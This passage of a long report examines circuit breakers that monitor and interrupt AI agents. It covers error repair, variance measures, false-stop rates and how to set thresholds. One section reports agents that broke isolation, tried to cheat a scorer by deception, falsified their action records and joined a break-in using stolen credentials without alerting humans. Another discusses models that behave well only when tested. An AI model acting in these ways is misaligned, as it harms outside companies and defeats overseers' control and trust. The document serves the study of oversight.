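Another argument for waiting is that agents often notice their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites. Two AI models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one, for a total of 1,403. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

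Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in the desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within three. A breaker that trips as soon as it detects an error will often stop an agent that would have repaired it. If the action can be undone, the breaker can simply wait a few steps. Waiting much longer makes less sense, although one repair took 78 steps.

Agents usually failed unless they repaired every error. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired all their errors, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty probably explains part of this difference, since agents are more likely both to repair their errors and to finish when a task is easy.

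Ideally, a breaker would wait only when the agent is going to fix its own error. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that reads up to five recent steps and judges whether the agent will recover. Depending on the agent, it identified 59–75% of the errors that stayed unrepaired, compared with 44–57% for a language model asked to make the same judgment. About three in ten of the predictor's warnings were about errors that the agent later fixed. Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any run, so they could not test whether acting on the predictions would help.

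Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did intervene, and used a cleaner comparison than Vasudev and colleagues. They paused Qwen3-14B partway through ALFWorld tasks and continued each run twice from the same state, once with an intervention and once without. They also switched off random sampling, so any difference came from the intervention. The main intervention was to have the agent look at its surroundings again.

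An unnecessary second look spoiled six of 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without new information did more harm, lowering success by 14.9 percentage points in a separate set of 67 tasks where nothing had been wrong. When Xiao and colleagues gave the agent an out-of-date description of the room, looking again helped more often than it hurt, rescuing 17 of 106 runs and spoiling ten.

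They used these paired results to train a program that estimates the agent's chance of success with and without a second look, and intervenes only when the benefit seems worth the risk. On 75 new tasks, each tried with correct information and with three kinds of faulty information, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs, spoiled two and never interrupted an agent that had correct information. A simpler detector that only looked for faulty information, and intervened about as often, raised success by 2 points, rescuing six runs and spoiling none. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

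Intervention can help even when an agent succeeds 70% of the time, if the breaker recognises a specific fault and has a suitable remedy. A general warning that the run may fail gives the agent much less information to act on. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for researchers to measure how many runs intervention rescues and how many it spoils on the same set of tasks.

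### Choosing among finished runs

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the most that intervention and selection could each achieve on HotpotQA. They assumed a critic that intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail, and a judge that always picks the better of two finished runs.

| Agent | One run, no intervention | Perfectly aimed intervention | Better of two finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
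| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Selection has the higher ceiling, by 2 to 7 points for all three agents, but it needs a complete second run. Like averaging, it helps less when an agent fails the same questions each time. If Qwen had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, at least one of two runs would be right 82% of the time (1 − 0.43²). The actual figure is 68%, because Qwen tends to repeat its failures.

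When two runs disagreed, Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose between them. It picked the right one in seven of 11 cases for GLM and two of eight for Qwen. These samples are too small to measure the critic's skill, but both results fall well short of perfect selection.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering with selection. The system it describes writes instructions for a language model that looks for a symptom in doctors' notes. It tries the instructions on 200 notes, analyzes the mistakes and rewrites the instructions, up to seven times. The final test uses another 200 notes.

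More rewriting often made the instructions worse. Results were least stable for brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID that appears in 3% of the notes. With some versions of the instructions the model found every case, and with others it found none. A version that found none could still be 95% accurate because nearly all the notes were negative.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. A guiding agent checked the results after each rewrite and, if they had not improved, paused the process and told the system to try another direction. A selector let all seven versions finish and chose the one that had done best on the first 200 notes. The table gives results on the final test as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system finds more of the real cases and flags fewer false ones.

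| Symptom | Share of notes | Seventh version, no remedy | Guiding agent | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For brain fog, the guiding agent reached 0.47 on the first 200 notes and 0.00 on the final test, so the instructions had overfitted to the notes they were developed on. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), Massachusetts General Hospital's summary for general readers, claims that the guiding agent made the swings more violent, but the research paper reports that it reduced them on the development notes and made the overfitting worse.

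The case against steering is weaker than the summary suggests. The guiding agent did better than no remedy for two of the three symptoms and matched the selector for one. It failed completely on one symptom, which appeared in only about six of the 200 test notes. The selector chose the first version for all three symptoms, so a breaker that ended the process after one version would have done just as well and saved six rounds of work.

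The selector also missed the best version for brain fog, the second, which scored 0.44. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem with choosing by score. An agent writing instructions for competition mathematics passed over its best-scoring candidate and submitted an untested combination of earlier ideas. The combination solved 78 of 150 test problems (52.0%), and the best-scoring candidate solved 74 (49.3%).

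Selection suited the hospital's system because every version was only text, and the first one could still be used with nothing to undo. If a purchasing agent ran twice, both runs would have placed their orders before anyone could choose between them.

### Training steadier agents

Training could reduce variance at the source, without extra runs or the risks of interruption, but there is little direct evidence yet that it works over long runs. The clearest sign comes from Sinha and colleagues, who found that earlier mistakes no longer made Qwen3 models more likely to make new ones when the models reasoned before answering.

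Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model they tested except Claude Sonnet 4. They think this is probably because models learn in training to backtrack and correct themselves. The models' developers don't publish how these budgets work, so this explanation is a guess.

Newer models may also be better at repairing errors. On desktop tasks where all three of Duan and colleagues' agents made mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both typically took two steps to repair an error. The two models differ in many ways besides training for recovery, so testing the effect of that training would require otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

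Developers can also try to make a model steadier by changing its instructions. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* describes a system that rewrites a model's instructions and rewards both accuracy and consistent answers when the wording changes. Rewarding stability reduced the number of answers that flipped. More accurate models in the study were not always more stable.

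Rewarding consistency alone would be risky. If an agent gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%, training it to always give its most common answer would make it consistently wrong.

### How far the case against interrupting applies to breakers

Vasudev and colleagues counted completed tasks, not harm avoided. By that measure, giving a wrong answer and deleting a customer database each count as one failure, and so does a task that a breaker ends to prevent the deletion. None of their three tests gave the agent anything valuable to destroy. Their results are therefore evidence against breakers meant to raise the success rate, but provide little evidence about a check on dangerous actions, where an operator has to weigh the harm against the interruption.

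They also tested only corrections, after which the agent immediately carried on. If a breaker instead pauses the run and calls a person, as OpenAI's monitor does, that person can dismiss a false alarm and let the agent continue from the same state. The share of successes spoiled, *d*, could then be close to zero, and so could the break-even failure rate. The main drawback would be the time the person spends. A breaker that ends the run rescues nothing and spoils every run it stops that would have succeeded.

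A person can also supply information that a critic's warning lacks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models by interrupting them with messages that added to, revised or withdrew part of the user's request. The messages generally improved success, but unevenly. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions the user had just changed, so calling a person doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the reply well.

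Stronger models might give different results. The critic had only 0.6 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter version was no more accurate, but it was trained on the same narrow set of tasks, so a leading model might still make a better critic. The three agents were also not among the strongest available in early 2026. A stronger agent fails less often, so interruptions have more successful runs to disrupt, but it may also handle interruptions better. Size alone doesn't ensure this, since MiniMax is a large model and lost the most performance. GLM and MiniMax responded so differently to the same critic that an operator can't assume either outcome. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the breaker before switching it on.

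## Are the failures that matter inconsistent ones?

A breaker that compares samples can't detect consistent errors, so its value depends on what share of an agent's serious failures are inconsistent. If only one in ten is inconsistent, the breaker will miss nearly all of them wherever the operator sets the threshold.

Hägele and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, made the most direct attempt to measure whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting with no consistent goal, which they call being a "hot mess". Their answer started an argument about AI risk in general, but the measurements are also relevant to breakers.

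### The share of error that varies

They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times, with a new random seed each time. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt. Statisticians traditionally estimate variance by training a model many times, but here the model stays fixed and only its input examples and sampling vary.

To get the error-incoherence of a whole set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors before dividing:

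error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose an agent tries three tasks ten times each, and a success scores 0 and a failure 1.

| Task | Failures in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Total | 15 | 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.50 |

The error-incoherence is 0.43 / 1.50, or about 0.29. Task C lowers the figure because it produces most of the error, and nearly all of its error is bias.

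With this scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that the agent would succeed if it reran a task after a randomly chosen failure. One of the 15 failures is on task A, where a new run succeeds 90% of the time. Five are on B (50%) and nine on C (10%), so the average chance of success is again 0.29. If a breaker compared each failed run with one new run, the new run would therefore succeed 29% of the time, and the breaker could detect the inconsistency. It could also catch a few of the cases where both runs failed, if they failed in visibly different ways.

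For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues' main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than squared differences. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between that average and the individual predictions. Squared error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar patterns.

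They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so all of these models are now old. The tasks were:

- GPQA's science questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leading models gave a probability for each option, which let them express doubt.
- SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software. Each attempt produces a list of the tests that the repaired program passes. Failing the same test every time counts as bias, and failing different tests counts largely as variance.
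- Questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Some versions offered no options, so there was no right answer to measure bias against. For these, Hägele and colleagues converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured only how widely they spread.
- An artificial task in which small models imitated a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

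### Longer reasoning and larger models

On all of these tasks, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. On GPQA, this relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of different sizes, even though the larger ones got more questions right. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose faster than that of any other model, including o4-mini.

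Harder questions take longer to think about, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length, and did the same on SWE-bench with the number of actions. On both tests, the longer samples had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. For an operator, unusually long reasoning therefore indicates that the model's errors will be more scattered, not that it is more likely to fail.

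Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer, while longer arguments can support several. Longer samples would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model answered.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance on every group of questions, but on the hardest group variance fell more slowly than bias.

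The same thing happened in the artificial task. As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. They also include an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

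Averaging samples also lowers error-incoherence. For the agent that missed each of ten questions once, averaging ten scores lowers error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.47, because bias then makes up more than half of a much smaller error.

### A large share of a small error

Error-incoherence does not measure how often an agent fails. A newer agent that fails 2% of its tasks, with 90% of that error due to variance, would be more error-incoherent than an older one that fails 20%, with half of that error due to variance.

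| Agent | Total error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| Newer | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.9 |

The newer agent has higher error-incoherence but less than a fifth of the older agent's variance. A breaker that compares samples could catch a larger share of the newer agent's failures, but there would be far fewer to catch. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent would fail 20, and a single rerun could detect about 18 of those failures, but the operator would pay for extra samples on all 1,000 tasks.

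RobertM, a member of the internet forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers debate, makes this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue harmful goals. One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would be safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would probably differ between copies and over time. The exception would be a harmful goal it had been trained to pursue.

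### Other objections and the authors' replies

RobertM also objects that the paper gives "coherent" a technical meaning but draws conclusions from its ordinary meaning. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

The authors accepted much of this. One wrote in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the paper doesn't study how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other. The conference abstract of Hägele and colleagues uses the term "incoherence", while the current version uses "error-incoherence". The authors also revised their blog post, and one of them apologised for how hastily they had written it. The post had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like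 industrial accidents, and the revised paper calls them "a piece of evidence". A new passage says that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

The dispute over model size is partly about which experiments to count. RobertM points out that the error-incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The author who replied counts three settings and finds a clear rise in two, the survey of opinions and the artificial optimiser. Neither involves a working agent, so the Qwen3 and Gemma results matter more for breakers, and those results are mixed.

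Another commenter called the effect of length trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes but don't make a model's goals worse, so the share of random mistakes must rise. The arithmetic doesn't support this. With right-or-wrong scoring, the variance share on a single task is 1 minus the failure rate, so a task that an agent fails more often has a lower error-incoherence. Error-incoherence can rise on harder questions only if failures there are spread more thinly over many questions, while failures on easier ones are concentrated on a few that the model nearly always gets wrong, and this pattern was not guaranteed.

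The most serious objection is that a model with a hidden harmful goal might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its measured errors would then be ordinary slips, so it would look inconsistent but friendly. An author replied that a deceptive model fits the framework as a case of bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true when the model acts on its goal, but a benchmark can't reveal the bias if the model never acts on that goal during the test.

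*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, high error-incoherence would be some evidence that a breaker has something to detect, but it wouldn't be enough to determine what the breaker should do after it trips.

### From benchmark errors to harmful actions

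None of these tasks gave a model the chance to do serious damage. The safety questions come closest, and Sonnet 4 answered one about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. But what a model says it would do if switched off may not match what it would actually do, so inconsistent answers don't show that its actions would be inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues compared complete attempts that all began from the same question, whereas a breaker that acts before the damage samples from the middle of a run, after the agent has built up a history. A failure that looks inconsistent across attempts from the start of a task can therefore look consistent across samples taken just before the harm.

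Suppose a vending-machine agent comes to believe that its business is dead in two of every ten runs, and closes the business 95% of the time when it believes this. The closure then happens in 19% of all runs, so its error-incoherence is 0.81 when measured from the start. The figure falls to 0.05 when measured from just before the closure, because nearly every sample makes the same choice. A breaker that resampled the last action would therefore usually let the closure through, which may be one reason Bouchard and Chauhan got weak results with that method.

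Benchmarks can also make failures look more consistent than they are. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer every time is scored as failing every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers found faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in *τ*-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers.

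This uncertainty also applies to Mehta's finding that Claude, the most accurate of four models, made 61% of its errors consistently. That figure may be compatible with the "hot mess" view, despite seeming to conflict with it. Claude answered most of those questions correctly, so they were fairly easy for it, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors on easy questions become more consistent as models grow. As agents improve, a variance breaker might therefore work less well on routine tasks but keep more of its value on tasks at the edge of their ability. No study has tested this directly.

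### Agents that held to an unauthorised aim

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity exercises, many of which were impossible to complete in the required way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

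Most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get a passing mark by deception. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were using the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. The project also outlasted individual agents. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to another with the same exercise and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

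Hundreds of agents even made the same mistake consistently for days. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions for signs of cheating, and they put great effort into ways of falsifying that record. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so a cheat the agents had worked out within hours would have been enough.

One agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The agents also made poor predictions, got in each other's way and sometimes crashed their own runs, but they kept to the same aim.

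The 90% figure should be treated cautiously as evidence about variance. The agents read the same messages and urged each other on, so they were not independent samples. The investigators' records also cover only agents that found the message board, and leave out the many thousands that didn't. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and caught some of those agents' errors only after some time.

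Nobody has published a test of whether a variance breaker would have tripped, so any answer is inference. It probably would not have tripped at the height of the attack, because most fresh samples from an agent that had just read the board would have joined too. It may have had a better chance earlier. Only a small minority of the agents launched reached the board, so the search that led them there may have been an unusual choice. But the agents had different exercises, and nearly all of those with an impossible one may have looked for a way to cheat.

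Comparing each agent's actions with its earlier plan might have flagged the moment it turned from its exercise to an outside company. That too is an inference, and an agent that had already planned to cheat by any available means would have been following its plan. Similarly, Sentinel needed a second detector for robots that put a blanket in the wrong place without hesitating. A check on consequences offered the clearest grounds for stopping these agents, since the user had authorised work only on the exercise.

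The incident doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind, and they worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. Agents that pursue a passing score by any means look like an example. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

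### Whether consistency has improved

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are still far from doing the same thing every time they try a task. If they were that consistent, comparing samples would be pointless, whatever caused their failures. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA research tasks and the 26 *τ*-bench airline tasks with no known faults. Each agent tried every task five times.

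Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The expression equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance, so this measures the amount of variance, whereas error-incoherence measures its share of the error.

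Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the leading ones did not reliably improve on both tests. A broader reliability score, which also covers how well an agent handles changed conditions and predicts its own success, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. Gains were moderate on *τ*-bench and almost absent on GAIA, even though accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so a breaker that compares exact sequences would trip often.

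Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Mehta found that at that setting, two models gave exactly the same answers each time they were run on 20 short questions. Rabanser and colleagues' tasks were longer, which leaves more room for tiny differences in computation to grow into different actions. The reasoning models also kept their normal randomness because users can't change their temperature.

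The low scores mean that a variance breaker would still find plenty of disagreement in recent agents, but they don't show whether it occurs in the failures that do harm. On *τ*-bench, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check for violations such as wrong refunds or unauthorised changes to a booking. The newest models committed far fewer, and most violations were mild or moderate, but the published results don't show whether the same violation recurred across the five runs. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share.

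### Rerunning real incidents

The question could be settled by returning to the moment before a real incident and letting the agent choose again, many times. An investigator would need the exact model, its settings, everything in its context, and a copy of the files and services it was using. The steps would be:

1. Restore the agent's state just before the harmful action, inside a closed copy of its environment.
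2. Sample the next action at least 30 times, and count how often the agent does the same harm.
3. Let each sample continue for a while, since an agent may do the same harm a few steps later by another route.
4. Repeat the count from earlier points, such as the first departure from the task and the very beginning.

The count shows how likely a breaker would have been to stop the harmful action. For example, a breaker might draw ten fresh samples and allow the proposed action only if at least eight match it. It would stop more than 99% of attempts at a harmful action that the agent takes 30% of the time, but only about 7% of attempts at one that the agent takes 90% of the time. Counts from earlier points would show whether the failure was still inconsistent when stopping the agent could have prevented it.

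One incident would be weak evidence. With 50 incidents, an estimate that half of them were inconsistent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. There may be enough cases for such an estimate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders.

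The Hugging Face case shows why a rerun can be difficult. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and about 7% contained tool results that the agents had falsified. A rerun would also have to freeze the message board, because each agent's choices depended on what hundreds of others had just written.

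Simpler incidents should be easier to rerun. Xiao and colleagues already restart agents from a saved state in a simulated household, and OpenAI tested its monitor for long runs by replaying situations in which its model had misbehaved. OpenAI could also replay those situations repeatedly without the monitor and publish how often the model misbehaved again.

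## How much legitimate work does a breaker block?

Most runs of a useful agent are good, and a breaker checks all of them, so even a tiny false-stop rate per action can interrupt a large share of legitimate work. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

A company runs an agent 1,000 times, with 50 actions per run, and the breaker checks every action. Without the breaker, 50 runs (5%) would fail and 950 would succeed. The breaker catches 80% of the failing runs and wrongly stops 0.4% of good actions, the rate Anthropic reported for auto mode in March.

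If *q* is the false-stop rate per check and the checks are independent, a good run with *n* checks has this chance of at least one false stop:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

In this example, the probability is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. The breaker stops about 173 good runs and 40 failing ones, so only about one in five stopped runs was failing.

The failure rate and the length of the runs both have a large effect on this result:

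| Runs that are failing | Actions per run | Good runs stopped at least once | Stopped runs that were failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 18% | 19% |
| 20% | 50 | 18% | 52% |
| 5% | 10 | 4% | 52% |
| 5% | 200 | 55% | 7% |

The table uses the same catch rate, 80% of failing runs, for every run length. In practice, a longer run gives the breaker more chances to catch a failure, but even if it caught every failing run of 200 actions, 91% of its stops would still be false.

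This breaker would stop nearly every good Vending-Bench 2 run, since each run lasts 3,000 messages. To stop no more than 5% of good runs, it would need a false-stop rate of about one in 1,000 actions for runs of 50 actions, and about one in 58,000 for runs of 3,000.

Real checks are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits that apply without that assumption. The share of good runs stopped is between *q* and *n* × *q*, or 0.4% and 20% here. The low end applies when all the false stops fall on the same few runs. If every run resumed after a false stop, the company would have about 190 false stops in total, but they might fall on 170 runs or on only 19 runs interrupted ten times each.

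A breaker looks much better when it monitors a weak agent. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, which failed 98 of 120 software repair tasks. The monitor combined ten conditions into seven rules about such things as repeated failed actions and tool errors. It stopped 29 of the failing runs and three of the 22 successful ones, so 91% of its stops were right, and it saved 34% of the tokens. If the same monitor worked equally well on an agent that fails only 5% of the time, about 10% of its stops would be right. The false-stop rate is also very uncertain, because three runs out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 35%.

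### When a stop is worth its cost

A breaker that is usually wrong can still be worth having if the failures are serious enough. Let *P* be the chance that the run is failing, *C* the cost of interrupting a good run and *H* the harm that a stop averts in a failing one. Pausing has an average cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*, and carrying on has an average cost of *P* × *H*. Pausing is therefore better when

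*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

*P* × (*C* + *H*) > *C*

*P* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

This restates the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *c*, because *H* is the loss averted minus the cost of the interruption. Vasudev and colleagues' break-even failure rate has the same form, with spoiled successes as *C* and rescued failures as *H*.

Suppose an agent wants to edit a file. Asking a person costs $2, and undoing a bad edit through version control would cost $2.50, so the breaker should pause only if the edit is more than 80% likely to be wrong (2 / 2.50). If the agent instead wants to delete a database, checking might take $20 of an engineer's time and prevent a $50,000 loss. The threshold for pausing then falls to about 0.04%.

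In the worked example, when the breaker trips, the run has a 19% chance of failing. That is easily high enough to justify interrupting the deletion, assuming that a failing run would delete the wrong thing, but not the edit. Of the roughly 787 runs that the breaker lets through, ten are failing, so a run that passes every check still has about a 1.3% chance of failing. That is roughly 30 times the threshold for the deletion, so the agent should ask before deleting the database even if the breaker has not tripped.

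*C* is much higher if a stop ends the run, because the work is lost. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, studied this case with small monitors that read a coding agent's last three steps and end runs that seem likely to fail. They show that stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if

share of spending saved > monitoring cost as a share of spending + share of successes lost

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, their main monitor ended 30 of 69 failing runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but also 40 of 144 successful ones. The cost per solved task fell by 24%. By their formula, total spending must have fallen by about 45%, while the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. This is a good trade for a company that can spend the savings on other tasks, but a bad one if a solved task is worth far more than the computing time it takes, because cost per solved task doesn't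 include the value of the lost solutions.

An accurate monitor can also cost more than it saves. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an easier set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study. Its monitoring avoided 16% of the agent's spending but cost 45% of what the agent would have spent unmonitored.

Operators often don't know *C* and *H*. Gao points out that false alarms do more damage in some applications than in others, but does not measure the damage. A common alternative is to set a limit on false stops, such as 5% of good runs, and choose a threshold that stays within it.

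### How a threshold can carry a guarantee

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting such a threshold. It uses a verifier, which is any model that scores how likely a run is to succeed after each step. The method turns these scores into a rule for stopping runs, and it limits the share of runs stopped among those that would have succeeded.

Stopping whenever the verifier gives less than a 5% chance of success would not provide that limit, even if the verifier's probabilities were accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, scaled to 100,000 runs, the verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. If both figures are right, 495 runs in the large group and 500 in the small one would succeed if left to finish. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance would therefore stop 495 of the 995 runs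 that would have succeeded, or about half.

Repeated checking adds to the problem, as in the worked example. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over twenty independent checks.

E-valuator avoids this by setting one threshold for the whole run. The operator collects successful runs and records the highest risk value each one reached. A run trips the breaker only if its highest value is above the threshold. If 95% of all successful runs have a maximum below the threshold, the breaker will stop only 5% of them, regardless of how often it checks. Sentinel's quantile threshold uses the same idea.

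#### Accumulating evidence

The method works with any risk value, but a good one rises quickly in failing runs and stays low in successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues use the density ratio:

*M* = probability of these scores in a failing run / probability of these scores in a successful run

Suppose a verifier gives only low or high scores, and each step is independent. Low scores make up 60% of the scores in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, so each low score multiplies *M* by 3. High scores make up 40% and 80%, so each one halves it. *M* starts at 1 and changes as follows:

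| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| *M* | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so *M* does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a breaker that trips at 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs. If the operator stopped each run when it reached 20, and more than one successful run in twenty did so, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. The same breaker would stop the run in the table at step 5.

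*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies this principle to programs that follow an object through a video. The evidence of failure grows when tracking quality falls below a chosen level, and the method raises an alert when that evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept. The false-alarm rate stays within α however many frames the program checks.

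Nobody knows the exact probabilities of an AI agent's scores, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. They train a simple statistical model for each step to predict success from the scores so far, then divide the predicted odds of failure by the agent's usual odds of failure. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, its usual odds of failure are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If its scores lower the predicted chance of success to 40%, the odds become 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so *M* is 1.5 / 0.25, or 6.

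Errors in these estimates can make *M* grow even in successful runs, so the limit of 20 might stop too many of them. A variant that relied on the theoretical limit exceeded its permitted false-stop rate on four of the six datasets. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from the highest values *M* reached in real successful runs.

#### Why it takes at least 59 successful runs

A threshold can still be too low if the collected runs are unusually calm. In E-valuator, α sets the maximum share of successful runs that the breaker may stop, and δ sets the allowed chance that an unlucky collection produces a threshold that stops more than that.

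The highest threshold that the data can support is the highest maximum among the *n* successful runs. This is too low only if all *n* maxima fall below the true level that separates the top 5% of runs from the rest. With α at 5%, the chance of that is 0.95^*n*. In general, the operator needs

(1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ

*n* ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the method requires 59 successful runs. Lowering α to 1% raises that to 299. The two risks add up, so when both are 5%, the overall chance of stopping a new successful run could be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs.

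Only successful runs count towards these numbers, and half of the collected data is used to estimate the density ratio. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would therefore need about 148 labelled runs to supply 59 successes for the threshold. The agent that Chen and colleagues monitored succeeds only 18% of the time, so it would need about 640.

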